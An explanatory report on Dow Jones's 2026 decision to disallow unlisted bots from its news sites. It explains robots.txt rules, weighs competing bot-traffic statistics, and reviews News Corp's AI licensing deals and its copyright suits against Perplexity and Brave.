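# Dow Jones's decision to disallow bots by default on its news sites

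## How websites tell bots what they may read

In May 2026 Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, told all bots except those on its approved list to stay off its consumer news sites. It disclosed the change to Nieman Lab, a publication about the news business, which reported it on 24 November in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

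A bot is a program that requests web pages automatically, and the Dow Jones rule applies to all of them. Known Agents, a company that identifies and counts bots, keeps an index of more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites. Deck reports that bots made about 34% of the page views on those sites over 90 days, and that only about 29% of those bots were AI-related. The rest were more traditional bots, such as search engine crawlers and archivers, which a publisher that disallows all bots by default must also consider.

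### What a publisher gets from each kind of bot

A crawler is a bot that moves through many pages to collect or index them. Publishers have long wanted visits from Googlebot and Bingbot, the search crawlers of Google and Microsoft. These copy pages into an index, the search engine shows a headline with a link, and some people click. A reader's visit through such a link is called a referral, and a news site can earn advertising or subscription money from it. AI companies now run search crawlers too. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot and Perplexity's PerplexityBot index pages so that a chatbot can find and cite them. If a publisher lets them in, the chatbot's answer may satisfy readers, who then never click through to the site. But Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic now warns publishers that they lose visibility by blocking its search bot.

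Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect text to train AI models and send no readers back to the publisher. The publisher pays to serve the pages and loses control of the text, and it gains only if the crawler's operator pays for a licence. A single visit by CCBot can supply many developers, because it gathers pages for Common Crawl, a foundation that gives away its copy of the web as an open dataset.

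User-triggered fetchers are harder to judge, because a person prompts each request. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, a bot named ChatGPT-User may open a news page to answer it. The publisher might gain a citation that an interested reader sees, or lose a visit that reader would otherwise have made. The publisher also has less control over these requests. OpenAI states in its documentation that, because a user starts them, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Its earlier wording on robots.txt had covered ChatGPT-User along with its other bots, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

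A scraper copies the content of pages for use elsewhere, and a third-party scraper is a company that sells the copies, or the access, to others. Zyte, which published *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, advertises both news articles and data for AI on its website. Webz.io runs a bot named omgilibot, and the list that Calvano used in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* gives its function as "Data is sold". According to the same list, Diffbot, another scraper, lets its customers decide whether to obey robots.txt. The publisher earns nothing from these sales and usually cannot see who the buyers are. It also has less bargaining power with AI companies if they can get its articles from a reseller.

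Some bots keep advertising and other site functions running. OpenAI, for example, recommends that advertisers allow its OAI-AdsBot, and companies such as Ahrefs and Semrush run bots for people who track how pages rank in search. These bots help explain why an approved list can be long; the Journal's has more than 60 entries.

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate user agents, the names by which bots identify themselves to websites, for search, training and user requests. A publisher can therefore, in principle, allow a company's search crawler and disallow its training crawler. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the rules on 569 startup websites in October and found only 15 that disallowed at least one training crawler while allowing every AI search crawler. Startups, however, want attention and have less to protect than newspapers do.

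### Robots.txt, 1994 to 2022

Publishers use robots.txt, a public file at the top level of a website, to tell bots what they may read. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a workshop paper, webmaster Martijn Koster created it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site. It was meant to help site owners manage the load on their servers. Other webmasters contributed, search engines adopted it, and for more than 20 years it worked as a convention without a formal standard.

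In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the robots.txt convention as a proposed standard, RFC 9309. Koster wrote it with three Google employees. In data from July 2025, Calvano found a robots.txt file with at least one rule on 94% of some 12 million websites.

The use of robots.txt against AI companies is much more recent. OpenAI documented GPTBot in August 2023, and that month the number of sites with a rule for it went from zero to almost 125,000. By November it was 578,000. Sites were using the same syntax, originally meant to limit the load on their servers, to set terms for the use of their writing.

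### How a bot finds its rules

The file consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more `User-agent` lines, which name the bots it covers, and continues with `Allow` and `Disallow` lines, which name parts of the site. The procedure that Koster, Illyes and colleagues set out in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* runs as follows:

1. The bot looks for a group that names its user agent. Capital letters make no difference, and if several groups name the bot, it combines them.
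2. If it finds such a group, it follows that group and ignores the one for `*`, the asterisk that stands for every other bot.
3. If it finds none, it follows the group for `*`. If the file has no such group either, no rules apply and the bot may read everything.

In a robots.txt file, a bot that has its own named group follows that group and ignores the `*` group. If a publisher blocks the account pages for all bots under `*` and then writes a separate group for Googlebot, Googlebot may read those pages unless the new group repeats the rule.

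Within its group, the bot compares the address it wants with the path on each `Allow` and `Disallow` line, starting from the first character. It follows the line with the longest matching path. If an `Allow` and a `Disallow` line match equally well, it follows `Allow`, and if nothing matches, it may fetch the page. `Disallow: /` blocks the whole site because every path begins with a slash, but any matching `Allow` line with a longer path overrides it. In a file that Calvano reproduces, the video company Vimeo blocked GPTBot with `Disallow: /` but allowed it into `/blog/` and several other marketing sections.

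The rules in robots.txt are requests and can't block a bot. Koster and colleagues write that they "are not a form of access authorization" and that crawlers "are requested to honor" them. They advise site owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a password, and warn that listing a private path in robots.txt makes its location public. This leaves open how many bots honour the rules and whether a court will enforce them.

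### The same three bots under two files

Publishers have mostly used robots.txt as a blocklist: they name the bots they refuse and allow all others. Here is a short one.

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

With an allowlist, the publisher instead names the bots it accepts and refuses the rest. A robots.txt policy that does this is a default disallow.

```
User-agent: Googlebot
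Disallow: /account/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

Suppose Googlebot, the search crawler, requests an article at `/markets/rates.html`. The blocklist has no group for Googlebot, so the crawler follows the `*` group. That group's only rule disallows `/account/`, which doesn't match the article's address, so Googlebot may read the article. The default-disallow file has a group for Googlebot with the same single rule, so Googlebot may read the article under that file too.

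The blocklist includes GPTBot, the known training crawler, so GPTBot may not read the article. The default-disallow file does not list GPTBot, so the rules for `*` apply. `Disallow: /` matches the article and `Allow: /about/` does not, so GPTBot may not read it under this file either.

Now a company launches a bot called NewBot. Neither publisher has heard of it, so neither file has a group for it, and the `*` group applies in both. NewBot may read the article and everything else outside `/account/` under the blocklist, but only the pages in `/about/` under the default disallow.

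The two policies differ in how they treat bots that a publisher has not heard of. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots. Its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard*, which tests the files of 1,000 leading publishers, reports that the average publisher's rules cover 21% of known AI scrapers. The company sells bot controls and so has an interest in emphasizing the gap, but other figures also show that publishers blocked the bots in the news and missed others. When ClaudeBot first appeared in Calvano's data, in December 2023, only 2,382 sites had a rule for it, and only 157 had one for PerplexityBot when it appeared the next month.

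Sites that block bots by name are especially likely to leave out third-party scrapers. Among 100 newspaper sites in Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026*, 51 had a `Disallow` rule for GPTBot and 26 had one for omgili, a Webz.io bot that collects data for sale. Only three disallowed all bots from the whole site. When the publisher People Inc. switched to an allowlist, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Search Engine Journal.

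An allowlist keeps out scrapers the publisher has never heard of, which a blocklist would let in, but it also keeps out new search engines and any advertising bots that nobody remembered to approve. Mehri and colleagues class this sort of block as "ambiguous", which is reasonable because a publisher can write a `Disallow` line for all bots without having considered the particular bot it blocks.

A default disallow does not cover one new kind of rule. On 30 October 2026, Kelley, who works at Anthropic, proposed a shared name, `__usage_ai-training`, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft submitted to the IETF. Publishers can write an ordinary group under that name to state which pages AI companies may train on. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would read the group, though none does yet; Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans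 to follow early that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that the group for `*` never matches the name used for the shared opt-out. A publisher that disallows every unlisted bot has therefore still not expressed the shared preference about training. This matters for the bots it allows, because their operators may want the same pages for more than one purpose. The new group governs only how a company uses a page, so a crawler can respect it and still fetch the page. Cooper (2026) adds in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the draft offers no equivalent for search and has no official status at the IETF, although support from the four companies could make it standard in practice.

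### Asking and refusing

Robots.txt works only if operators program their bots to read the file and comply. A server-level block doesn't depend on the operator's compliance, because the website's server, or a network provider such as Cloudflare or Akamai that handles the site's traffic, refuses to deliver the page to the bot. The server or provider can check the user agent and internet address of each request and return an error code instead of the article. OpenAI publishes the addresses that GPTBot uses, which helps websites distinguish it from impostors.

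Robots.txt and firewalls operate independently. Mehri and colleagues note that a firewall can refuse a crawler that robots.txt allows. If a site has a strict robots.txt but no firewall rule to enforce it, a bot that ignores the file can still get the page. Nakashima (2026) recounts in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* that Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area, added a block after AI bots ignored its robots.txt. The change Dow Jones described to Nieman Lab was to robots.txt.

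Blocking has drawbacks too. A firewall has to inspect every request, whereas a bot that obeys `Disallow: /` never requests the article, which saves the server work. Known Agents argues that firewalls take time and money and slow pages down for readers. A block also works only on bots that the server can recognise, and some bots hide their identity.

A firewall that blocks bots from robots.txt along with the rest of a site can undo the rules in that file. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that requests robots.txt and receives an error in the 400 range may treat the site as having no rules, and firewalls commonly send unwelcome bots a 403 error. A publisher that wants to use both robots.txt and a firewall therefore has to let bots fetch robots.txt even if it blocks them from everything else.

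## What Dow Jones changed, and why

Until May 2026, Dow Jones added unwanted bots to a blocklist one by one. That month it rewrote the robots.txt file on each of its consumer news sites to use an allowlist instead, according to Deck.

The rule covers both free and paid sites. Deck names The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch. Roush (2026), in *Dow Jones shuts the door on unwelcome bots*, also lists Investor's Business Daily among Dow Jones's titles. It fits the description, though Nieman Lab does not mention it. The word "consumer" presumably excludes products sold to businesses, such as the Factiva news database. The rule probably matters most on the free sites, because a paywall can already keep the full text from a bot without a subscription, while a free site sends the whole article to any bot that requests it unless the server refuses.

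Robots.txt is public, so any bot that checked the file in May could read the new rules immediately. The rest of the news business heard about them six months later, on 24 November.

### The bots on the list

Of the 60-odd bots on The Wall Street Journal's allowlist, Deck identifies only search engine crawlers and three bots run by OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with News Corp worth more than $250 million. Editor and Publisher's *Dow Jones disallows bots by default as publishers demand control* and Roush's post rely on Nieman Lab and name no other bots. None of the three accounts lists the remaining bots or those that Dow Jones refused before May. They also don't specify whether Barron's and MarketWatch admit the same bots as the Journal, or whether an admitted bot may read the whole site.

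Even the OpenAI entries are somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI has at least four bots. The three on the list are most likely GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, since OAI-AdsBot mainly concerns advertisers. If GPTBot is on the list, Dow Jones is letting OpenAI collect articles for training as well as for ChatGPT's answers.

A company doesn't need a licence for its bot to be on the list of allowed bots. OpenAI pays News Corp, but search engines have traditionally sent publishers readers instead of money. Google's search crawler, which is almost certainly on the list, also collects material for Google's AI answers, so Dow Jones can't easily allow it for search referrals without also supplying those answers.

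### Evans's reasons

Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, told Nieman Lab that the company was responding to a change in what bots do. Bot traffic used to be "discovery-oriented", meaning it helped people find articles. More of it now comes from systems that "ingest, summarize, or otherwise benefit from our content" without any relationship with the publisher. Evans also said there was "astronomical growth" in bot traffic while referrals and human visits to news sites were shrinking.

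Evans says the new file "signals to third parties that they must negotiate and partner directly with us". A default disallow does this better than a blocklist. Under a blocklist, an AI start-up that Dow Jones had never heard of could have crawled the Journal and truthfully claimed that it had obeyed the file. Now the start-up has to ignore a refusal, do without the articles or contact Dow Jones. It can also see that the file allows OpenAI, which pays.

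Reuters and Time had also moved to allowlists by June. Alphonse Hardel, who leads content licensing at Reuters, gave much the same reason. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, he calls robots.txt "non-binding" but thinks it strengthens the message that anyone who wants the content should start a conversation. Known Agents goes further and argues that each publisher with broad rules adds to the bargaining power of all the others. That view suits the company's interests and is hard to check, since AI companies rarely explain why they decided to negotiate.

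### Has bot traffic grown that fast?

Cloudflare's data support Evans's claim that what bots do has changed, though less strongly than the company's headline figures suggest. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that in June 2026 AI training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, up from 22% in spring 2025.

Cloudflare has since relabelled some of this traffic from "search" to "training", including in its past figures, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Under the new labels, training rose from 40.8% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2025 to 47.6% a year later, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 30 points in Weiss and colleagues' comparison. Their comparison starts a season earlier, so some of the difference may be real growth during 2025.

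AI search crawling, which can at least lead to a link, rose from 1.3% to 8.3% over the same year. But Google's share of requests from all verified bots (those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed) fell from 38% to 27%. This fits Evans's account, since Google's crawler still sends publishers the most readers.

The claim of "astronomical growth" is harder to defend for bots as a whole. Known Agents' figure for bots, 34% of pageviews, comes from sites that use the company's own analytics tools. These sites are not a random sample, according to the methodology of Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, although Deck describes them as randomly selected.

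Bots made 34% of pageviews on those sites, and 29% of bot traffic was AI-related, so AI bots made roughly one pageview in ten (0.34 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10). People made about 66% of pageviews, and traditional bots made the remaining 24%. Bingbot was the busiest bot, with 8.5% of bot activity. ClaudeBot, the busiest training crawler, had 3.1%.

The 10% is approximate. Known Agents calculates a rate for each site and then averages them, so a hobby blog counts as much as a newspaper. It also counts only the bots it recognises and records bots that pass for people as human visitors, so the true share is probably higher.

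The index doesn't show explosive growth either. The bots' share was up 2% on the previous 90 days. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* had put bots at about 40% of visits to the average website, with the same 29% AI-related. Taken at face value, that would mean the bots' share has fallen since 2025. The drop doesn't support Evans's case, though it may mean nothing, because the set of participating sites changes over time.

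Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic dashboard, offers a better series. According to TechnologyChecker's readings, bots made 30.1% of all requests in the third quarter of 2025, 32.6% in May 2026, when Dow Jones made its switch, and 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. For every 100 requests by people, bots made 43 in the earlier quarter and 55 in the later one, an increase of 28%. That is fast growth, but few people would call it astronomical. The bots' share jumped by about two points in several countries on 24 September, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic, so a little of the increase may not be growth.

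Some kinds of bot have multiplied. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites figures from HUMAN Security, a company that sells defences against bots. In HUMAN Security's data, scraper traffic rose 597% in a year, or about sevenfold. Traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851%, though such agents are still a very small share of the total in Known Agents' index. The scraper figure is closest to Evans's complaint, and a large business publisher may well attract more scrapers than most sites. Dow Jones could measure scraper traffic on its own sites from its server logs, but Evans's published remarks include no figures from them.

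Evans's claim about human readers is better supported. In some of the most heavily crawled categories of website, human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year, according to Weiss and colleagues. That is the worst case, and the figure comes from a company that sells publishers tools to block bots and charge them. But other measurements also show that AI companies send few readers to websites. In Known Agents' index, chatbots supply 0.1% of human pageviews. AI bots therefore make between 100 and 300 pageviews for every one by a person who arrived from a chatbot. The range is wide because the 0.1% is rounded.

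The same index is bad news for business publishers in particular, because finance sites rank second among all categories for pages that AI assistants fetch and for estimated citations in chatbot answers, but only seventh for clicks. News sites make the top 15 for citations but not for clicks.

Cloudflare measures the exchange as the number of pages a company crawls for each visitor it refers. In the third quarter of 2026 that number was 1,083 for Perplexity, 988 for Anthropic, 309 for OpenAI and about 5 for Google, according to TechnologyChecker. These ratios can change sharply between quarters, and Anthropic's had been 5,143 one quarter earlier. News sites get a somewhat better return. An undated Cloudflare breakdown for news and publication sites gives ratios of 2,500 for Anthropic, 152 for OpenAI and 33 for Perplexity, all lower than the companies' ratios for the web as a whole at the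 time.

### Why Cloudflare has two answers

On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* reported that more than half the traffic to sites on its network was automated. The next day, TechnologyChecker took data from Cloudflare's dashboard and got 36% for September. Other companies' estimates vary within the same range.

| Measure | What it counts | Period | Bots' share | Reported by |
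|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Agents index | Pageviews by bots the company recognises, with equal weight for each site | 90 days to November 2026 | 34% | Deck |
| Cloudflare, all traffic | Every request, including those for images, scripts and app data | July to September 2026 | 35.5% | TechnologyChecker |
| Cloudflare, web pages | Requests for HTML pages only | June 2026 | 57.5% | Osmonbekov |
| Thales, a French security company | Automated traffic to the applications it protects | 2026 report | 53% | Osmonbekov |

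Cloudflare gets its higher figure by counting only requests for web pages. The marketing publication Affiverse quotes Cloudflare as saying that the chart behind the figure covers requests "to HTML content", the code that carries a page's text and structure.

When a person opens an article, the browser requests the HTML and then sends separate requests for the photographs, fonts, scripts and advertisements. A bot collecting only the text can stop after the HTML. People therefore make up a larger share of all requests than of page requests. Apps add to the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* explains that people spend much of their time online in apps, streaming video and scrolling through feeds, all of which produce page requests at a lower rate than bots do.

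In June, bots made 57.5% of page requests and 34.8% of all requests. People therefore made 0.74 page requests for every page request by a bot, and 1.87 requests of any kind for every bot request. Dividing 1.87 by 0.74 shows that, for each page they requested, people generated about 2.5 times as many total requests as bots did.

Cloudflare has not always been careful to explain which figure it is using. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that the same Cloudflare dashboard shows about two-thirds human traffic when a visitor selects "All". The correction is fair, and it applies equally to Weiss and colleagues, who write that over half of "traffic on the Internet" is non-human. The accusation of lying goes too far, because Cloudflare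 labels the chart as HTML only. Still, Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the larger number, since it sells a service that charges bots for access.

Even the date of the crossover is uncertain. Osmonbekov puts it in June, while *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) puts it in May, the month of Dow Jones's switch. Prince called the data "a bit messy". Nothing in Evans's remarks suggests that Dow Jones was reacting to Cloudflare's chart.

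Cloudflare's count of page requests is probably more useful than its other count to a news publisher worried about copying, because a bot that fetches an article's HTML normally gets the text.

Known Agents also counts pages, and its 34% is close to Cloudflare's figure for all requests only by coincidence. Known Agents covers different sites, gives each the same weight and leaves out bots it can't identify, while Cloudflare includes traffic that merely looks automated. Thales has a different bias because security companies, as TechnologyChecker notes, mostly watch the parts of websites where abusive bots gather, such as login and checkout pages. No single company can see the whole web, as Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov. All of these companies also have trouble detecting bots that behave like people.

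### How unusual the policy is

About 2% of leading English-language publishers disallow all bots by default, according to Deck, who cites Known Agents' analysis of 1,000 publishers' robots.txt files. That is about 20 sites, including Reuters, Bloomberg Law, Publishers Weekly and The Register, a British technology news site. Known Agents' public leaderboard leaves out sites with a blanket rule unless a visitor changes a filter.

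Zyte's count of three in 100 newspaper sites is similar. Ten of those 100 had no robots.txt file at all.

Websites have become much more restrictive toward crawlers in other ways. On Cloudflare's network, the share of crawler requests that ended in an error in the 400 range rose from 14% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37% a year later, according to TechnologyChecker. These errors come from servers and firewalls, not from robots.txt. TechnologyChecker counts them all as blocks, which overstates blocking because a request for a missing page returns an error in the same range. But missing pages are unlikely to account for most of the increase. The 2% covers only one of the several ways publishers can keep bots out.

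The 2% also reflects fewer independent decisions than it seems to. Deck names six newspapers owned by News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company, among the sites: The Australian, The Daily Telegraph in Sydney and the Herald Sun in Melbourne, and in Britain The Times, The Sun and The Scottish Sun. They make up close to a third of the 20 or so sites, not counting any of Dow Jones's own. Deck does not report a group-wide order or which titles moved first, and Evans spoke only for Dow Jones. But in the week before Nieman Lab's article, News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, told CNBC that the company would try to persuade AI companies to pay for its journalism, "or we'll sue you".

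## News Corp's licences and lawsuits

When Thomson threatened in November 2026 to sue AI companies that wouldn't pay, News Corp had already sold licences to OpenAI and Meta. It was also in court with Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and with Brave, which runs a search engine and sells search results to AI companies.

The Dow Jones allowlist could help News Corp with both licences and lawsuits, because it makes access something the company can sell and gives unlicensed companies notice that their bots are not allowed.

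### What OpenAI and Meta bought

News Corp and OpenAI announced their agreement in May 2024, two years before Dow Jones rewrote its robots.txt files. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) doesn't give an end date or a price, so the price of more than $250 million comes from press reports.

The agreement lets OpenAI display News Corp's journalism when it answers users' questions and use that journalism "to enhance its products". It covers current and archived articles from 15 named titles, including The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, MarketWatch and Investor's Business Daily, and from some unnamed ones. It excludes News Corp's other businesses, such as the book publisher HarperCollins. The announcement doesn't mention Factiva.

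The first permission explains why Dow Jones would admit OpenAI's search crawler and its user-triggered fetcher, since ChatGPT can't quote this morning's Journal unless OpenAI can retrieve it. The second permission is vaguer. The word "training" doesn't appear in the announcement, but enhancing a product could easily include training the model behind it, so GPTBot would fit on the list too. OpenAI may also receive some articles through a direct feed, since the announcement doesn't explain how the promised "access" works.

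Meta's licence is worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). At that rate, Meta would need five years to match the reported value of the OpenAI agreement. News Corp's *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), filed in the Brave case in July, describes both agreements as multi-year deals for archived and current content. Meta's bots may be among the entries Nieman Lab didn't identify on the Journal's allowlist.

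News Corp's licensing prices are high for news, and few publishers can expect the same terms, whatever they put in robots.txt. For comparison, Tobitt cites estimates of about $5 million a year for OpenAI's deal with the publisher of The Times of India and $3 million for its deal with the Indian Express Group.

On an earnings call in August 2026, Thomson told investors that News Corp was in "advanced discussions" with several other companies, so more licences may follow (Katz, 2026, *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*). He also warned that the customers of AI companies that take News Corp's content could be drawn into its lawsuits. If the threat is credible, it gives businesses a reason to ask their AI suppliers where the text comes from.

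### What the licences are worth to News Corp

In its court filing, News Corp calls the revenue from the AI licensing market "substantial, quantifiable" but gives no figure. The company's results give only indirect evidence. Additional content licensing revenue and the World Cup helped its News Media unit in the June quarter of 2026, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). The unit's revenue rose 5% to $574 million, an increase of about $27 million. Some of the increase may have come from licensees other than AI companies, and News Corp reports Dow Jones's results separately.

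At the reported prices, OpenAI would pay News Corp roughly $50 million a year if their agreement runs for five years, which is a guess, and Meta would pay up to $50 million more. Together that would be about 1% of News Corp's $9.03 billion revenue in the year to June 2026.

The share of profit could be larger. Walen (2026) reports in *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump* that the company's total segment EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, was just over $1.6 billion. News Corp has already paid for the journalism, so most of a licence fee is presumably profit, and $100 million would be about 6% of that total. This is enough to justify high legal costs, though News Corp doesn't depend on it.

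The company's net income also rose from a year earlier in its latest results, for the quarter to September, according to dpa-AFX's *News Corp. Q1 Profit Rises As Revenue Increases* (2026). A rise in total profit doesn't show how much came from AI licences.

### The case against Perplexity

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, the News Corp company that owns the New York Post, sued Perplexity in federal court in Manhattan on 21 October 2024. To answer a question, Perplexity searches an index of text copied from other sources and passes the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The publishers object that it lets readers "Skip the Links", a phrase they attribute to Perplexity, and so costs them subscriptions and advertising.

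Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the publishers' three claims. The first is that Perplexity infringes copyright when it copies articles into its index. The second is that its answers reproduce some articles in whole or in part. In one example, a paying user asked for the text of a New York Post article and got all of it. The third, a trademark claim, is that Perplexity invents passages and attributes them to the Journal and the Post.

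The first claim matters most for a policy on bots. If copying an article into an index is unlawful, Perplexity would be liable even if every answer were a careful paraphrase. If only the answers can infringe copyright, Perplexity could keep collecting articles and train its model not to quote them at length.

Perplexity argues that its system draws on public facts, which copyright doesn't cover, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Anyone may indeed report facts they learned from the Journal, but copyright protects the wording, so this defence is a poor answer to the claim that Perplexity reproduced a whole article. In a separate suit by CNN, Perplexity argues that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

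In August 2025, Judge Failla refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California. Perplexity had argued mainly that New York was the wrong place to sue, but she cited the company's office, staff and advertising there. At that stage she had to accept the publishers' factual allegations as true, and she didn't decide whether the copying was fair use, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

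In March 2026 a judge refused the publishers' request to make Perplexity hand over documents on how it measures and optimises its product's performance, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The case was still running in July, when News Corp cited it in the Brave dispute. None of these rulings addressed fair use.

### The case against Brave

News Corp accused Brave of being a reseller. In May 2023 Brave launched its Search API, a paid service that lets other companies' software query Brave's search index and receive text from it. News Corp objected to a more expensive tier called "Data for AI", but not to Brave's ordinary search results, which showed short excerpts and sent readers to News Corp's sites.

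According to News Corp's filing, until at least March 2025 this tier returned up to five excerpts of about 150 to 260 words for each search result. Five of the longest would total about 1,300 words, more than many news articles contain. The filing's examples include about 120 words of verbatim text from a Journal article, 140 from a Barron's article and 215 from a Post article. They also include a Post article that Brave's service reproduced almost unchanged.

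Brave's prices started at $5 per thousand queries. News Corp alleges that Perplexity, Cohere and Mistral are customers, but only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. If News Corp is right, an AI company could get the substance of the Journal's reporting from Brave without negotiating with Dow Jones.

News Corp also accused Brave of masking its crawlers so that publishers could not detect or reliably block them. Masking of this kind is a good argument for disallowing bots by default, because the rule then covers even bots with no recognisable name, though it can't force Brave to comply.

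The dispute began on 27 February 2025, when News Corp sent Brave a letter demanding that it stop using News Corp's content and reply within 14 days. Brave sued 13 days later, asking a federal court in California to declare its practices lawful. In June the two sides agreed to drop that case and negotiate. News Corp says that after nearly a year it believed it had a deal, but Brave walked away. Brave sued again on 19 May 2026. Dow Jones changed its robots.txt files the same month, possibly by coincidence.

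Dow Jones and NYP Holdings countersued Brave in July. They asked the court to stop the copying, order Brave to destroy any index containing their articles, and award up to $150,000 for each infringement. Thomson called Brave's conduct "tacky tech trafficking", as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters.

According to *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026), the companies dismissed all claims and counterclaims with prejudice on 2 December 2026 and did not disclose the terms. The dismissal means that neither can bring the same claims again. Brave may have paid, bought a licence or agreed to leave News Corp's sites alone.

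The settlement also let both sides avoid a ruling on fair use. Another court may still rule on the question, because The New York Times, the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel had sued Brave a month earlier over similar conduct (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*).

### The argument for open access

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

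Brave (2025) argued in its first complaint that all four fair use factors favoured it, and that every search engine must index websites' content "to exist". The argument is strong for ordinary search, because nobody could build a search engine if they first had to buy a licence from each of millions of websites. This would also burden small competitors most. Brave put its own share of the search market below 1% and Google's at nearly 90%, according to Claims Journal's *News Corp Sued by Brave Software, A Google Search Engine Rival* (2025). Disallowing bots by default raises the same concern even without a lawsuit, because a new search engine doesn't start on the list of allowed bots.

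Brave added that chatbots rely on search engines, so News Corp's demands threatened progress in generative AI. This argument is less persuasive, because OpenAI and Meta both pay News Corp and both seem to have kept making progress.

The case for fair use is also weaker for the long excerpts that Brave sold to businesses. A traditional search excerpt, which News Corp puts at about 50 words, encourages readers to click through to the article. But when a chatbot receives several 250-word excerpts, its readers may have no reason to visit the publisher's site.

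News Corp's main legal argument concerns the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. It points to its own licences and to those of other publishers, such as the ones Axel Springer and the Financial Times signed with OpenAI and the one the Associated Press (AP) signed with Google. It argues that if AI companies already pay for news, an unlicensed copy costs the publisher a sale. Each licence News Corp signs therefore brings in a fee and also strengthens its next lawsuit.

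The argument from lost fees is somewhat circular. An AI company owes a fee only if its use isn't fair, so the lost fee can't by itself prove that the use is unfair. The argument is stronger against Brave, which sold excerpts to the same kind of customer that News Corp wanted, than against a company that trained a model and never showed anyone the articles.

The US government told the court hearing The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft that training AI on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Publishers can cite a federal appeals court's ruling against a legal research start-up, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case. Neither the government's position nor that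 ruling settles the Perplexity case, which is mainly about copying articles to answer questions.

### Does refusing bots bring in buyers?

Dow Jones says that its allowlist tells companies to negotiate. That is a statement of intent, and the evidence that it works is thin.

OpenAI signed two years before the switch, so the allowlist can't have caused that agreement. Meta had a licence by July 2026, at most about two months after the switch. News Corp negotiated with Brave for nearly a year, so its talks with Meta probably also began before May. The allowlist might have contributed to the "advanced discussions" Thomson mentioned in August, but he has a strong incentive to talk up demand, and the companies may have negotiated because they feared a lawsuit or wanted the journalism.

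Brave is the closest thing to a test of whether a company that stops crawling a publisher's sites will then buy a licence. News Corp believes that Brave stopped crawling its sites around March 2025, soon after the legal letter. If so, the threat to sue got Brave to stop within weeks, which robots.txt can't force a crawler to do. But Brave then went more than a year without fresh copies from those sites and still didn't sign a licence. One possible reason is that articles also circulate elsewhere on the web, where News Corp suspected Brave of continuing to copy them.

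Other deals show that AI companies want news, but not that blocking bots makes them pay for it. Condé Nast recently signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Anthropic relied on fair use for years before first paying a news publisher, AP, in November 2026. Ehsan links that deal to election night, when a chatbot needs results that no archive contains (2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

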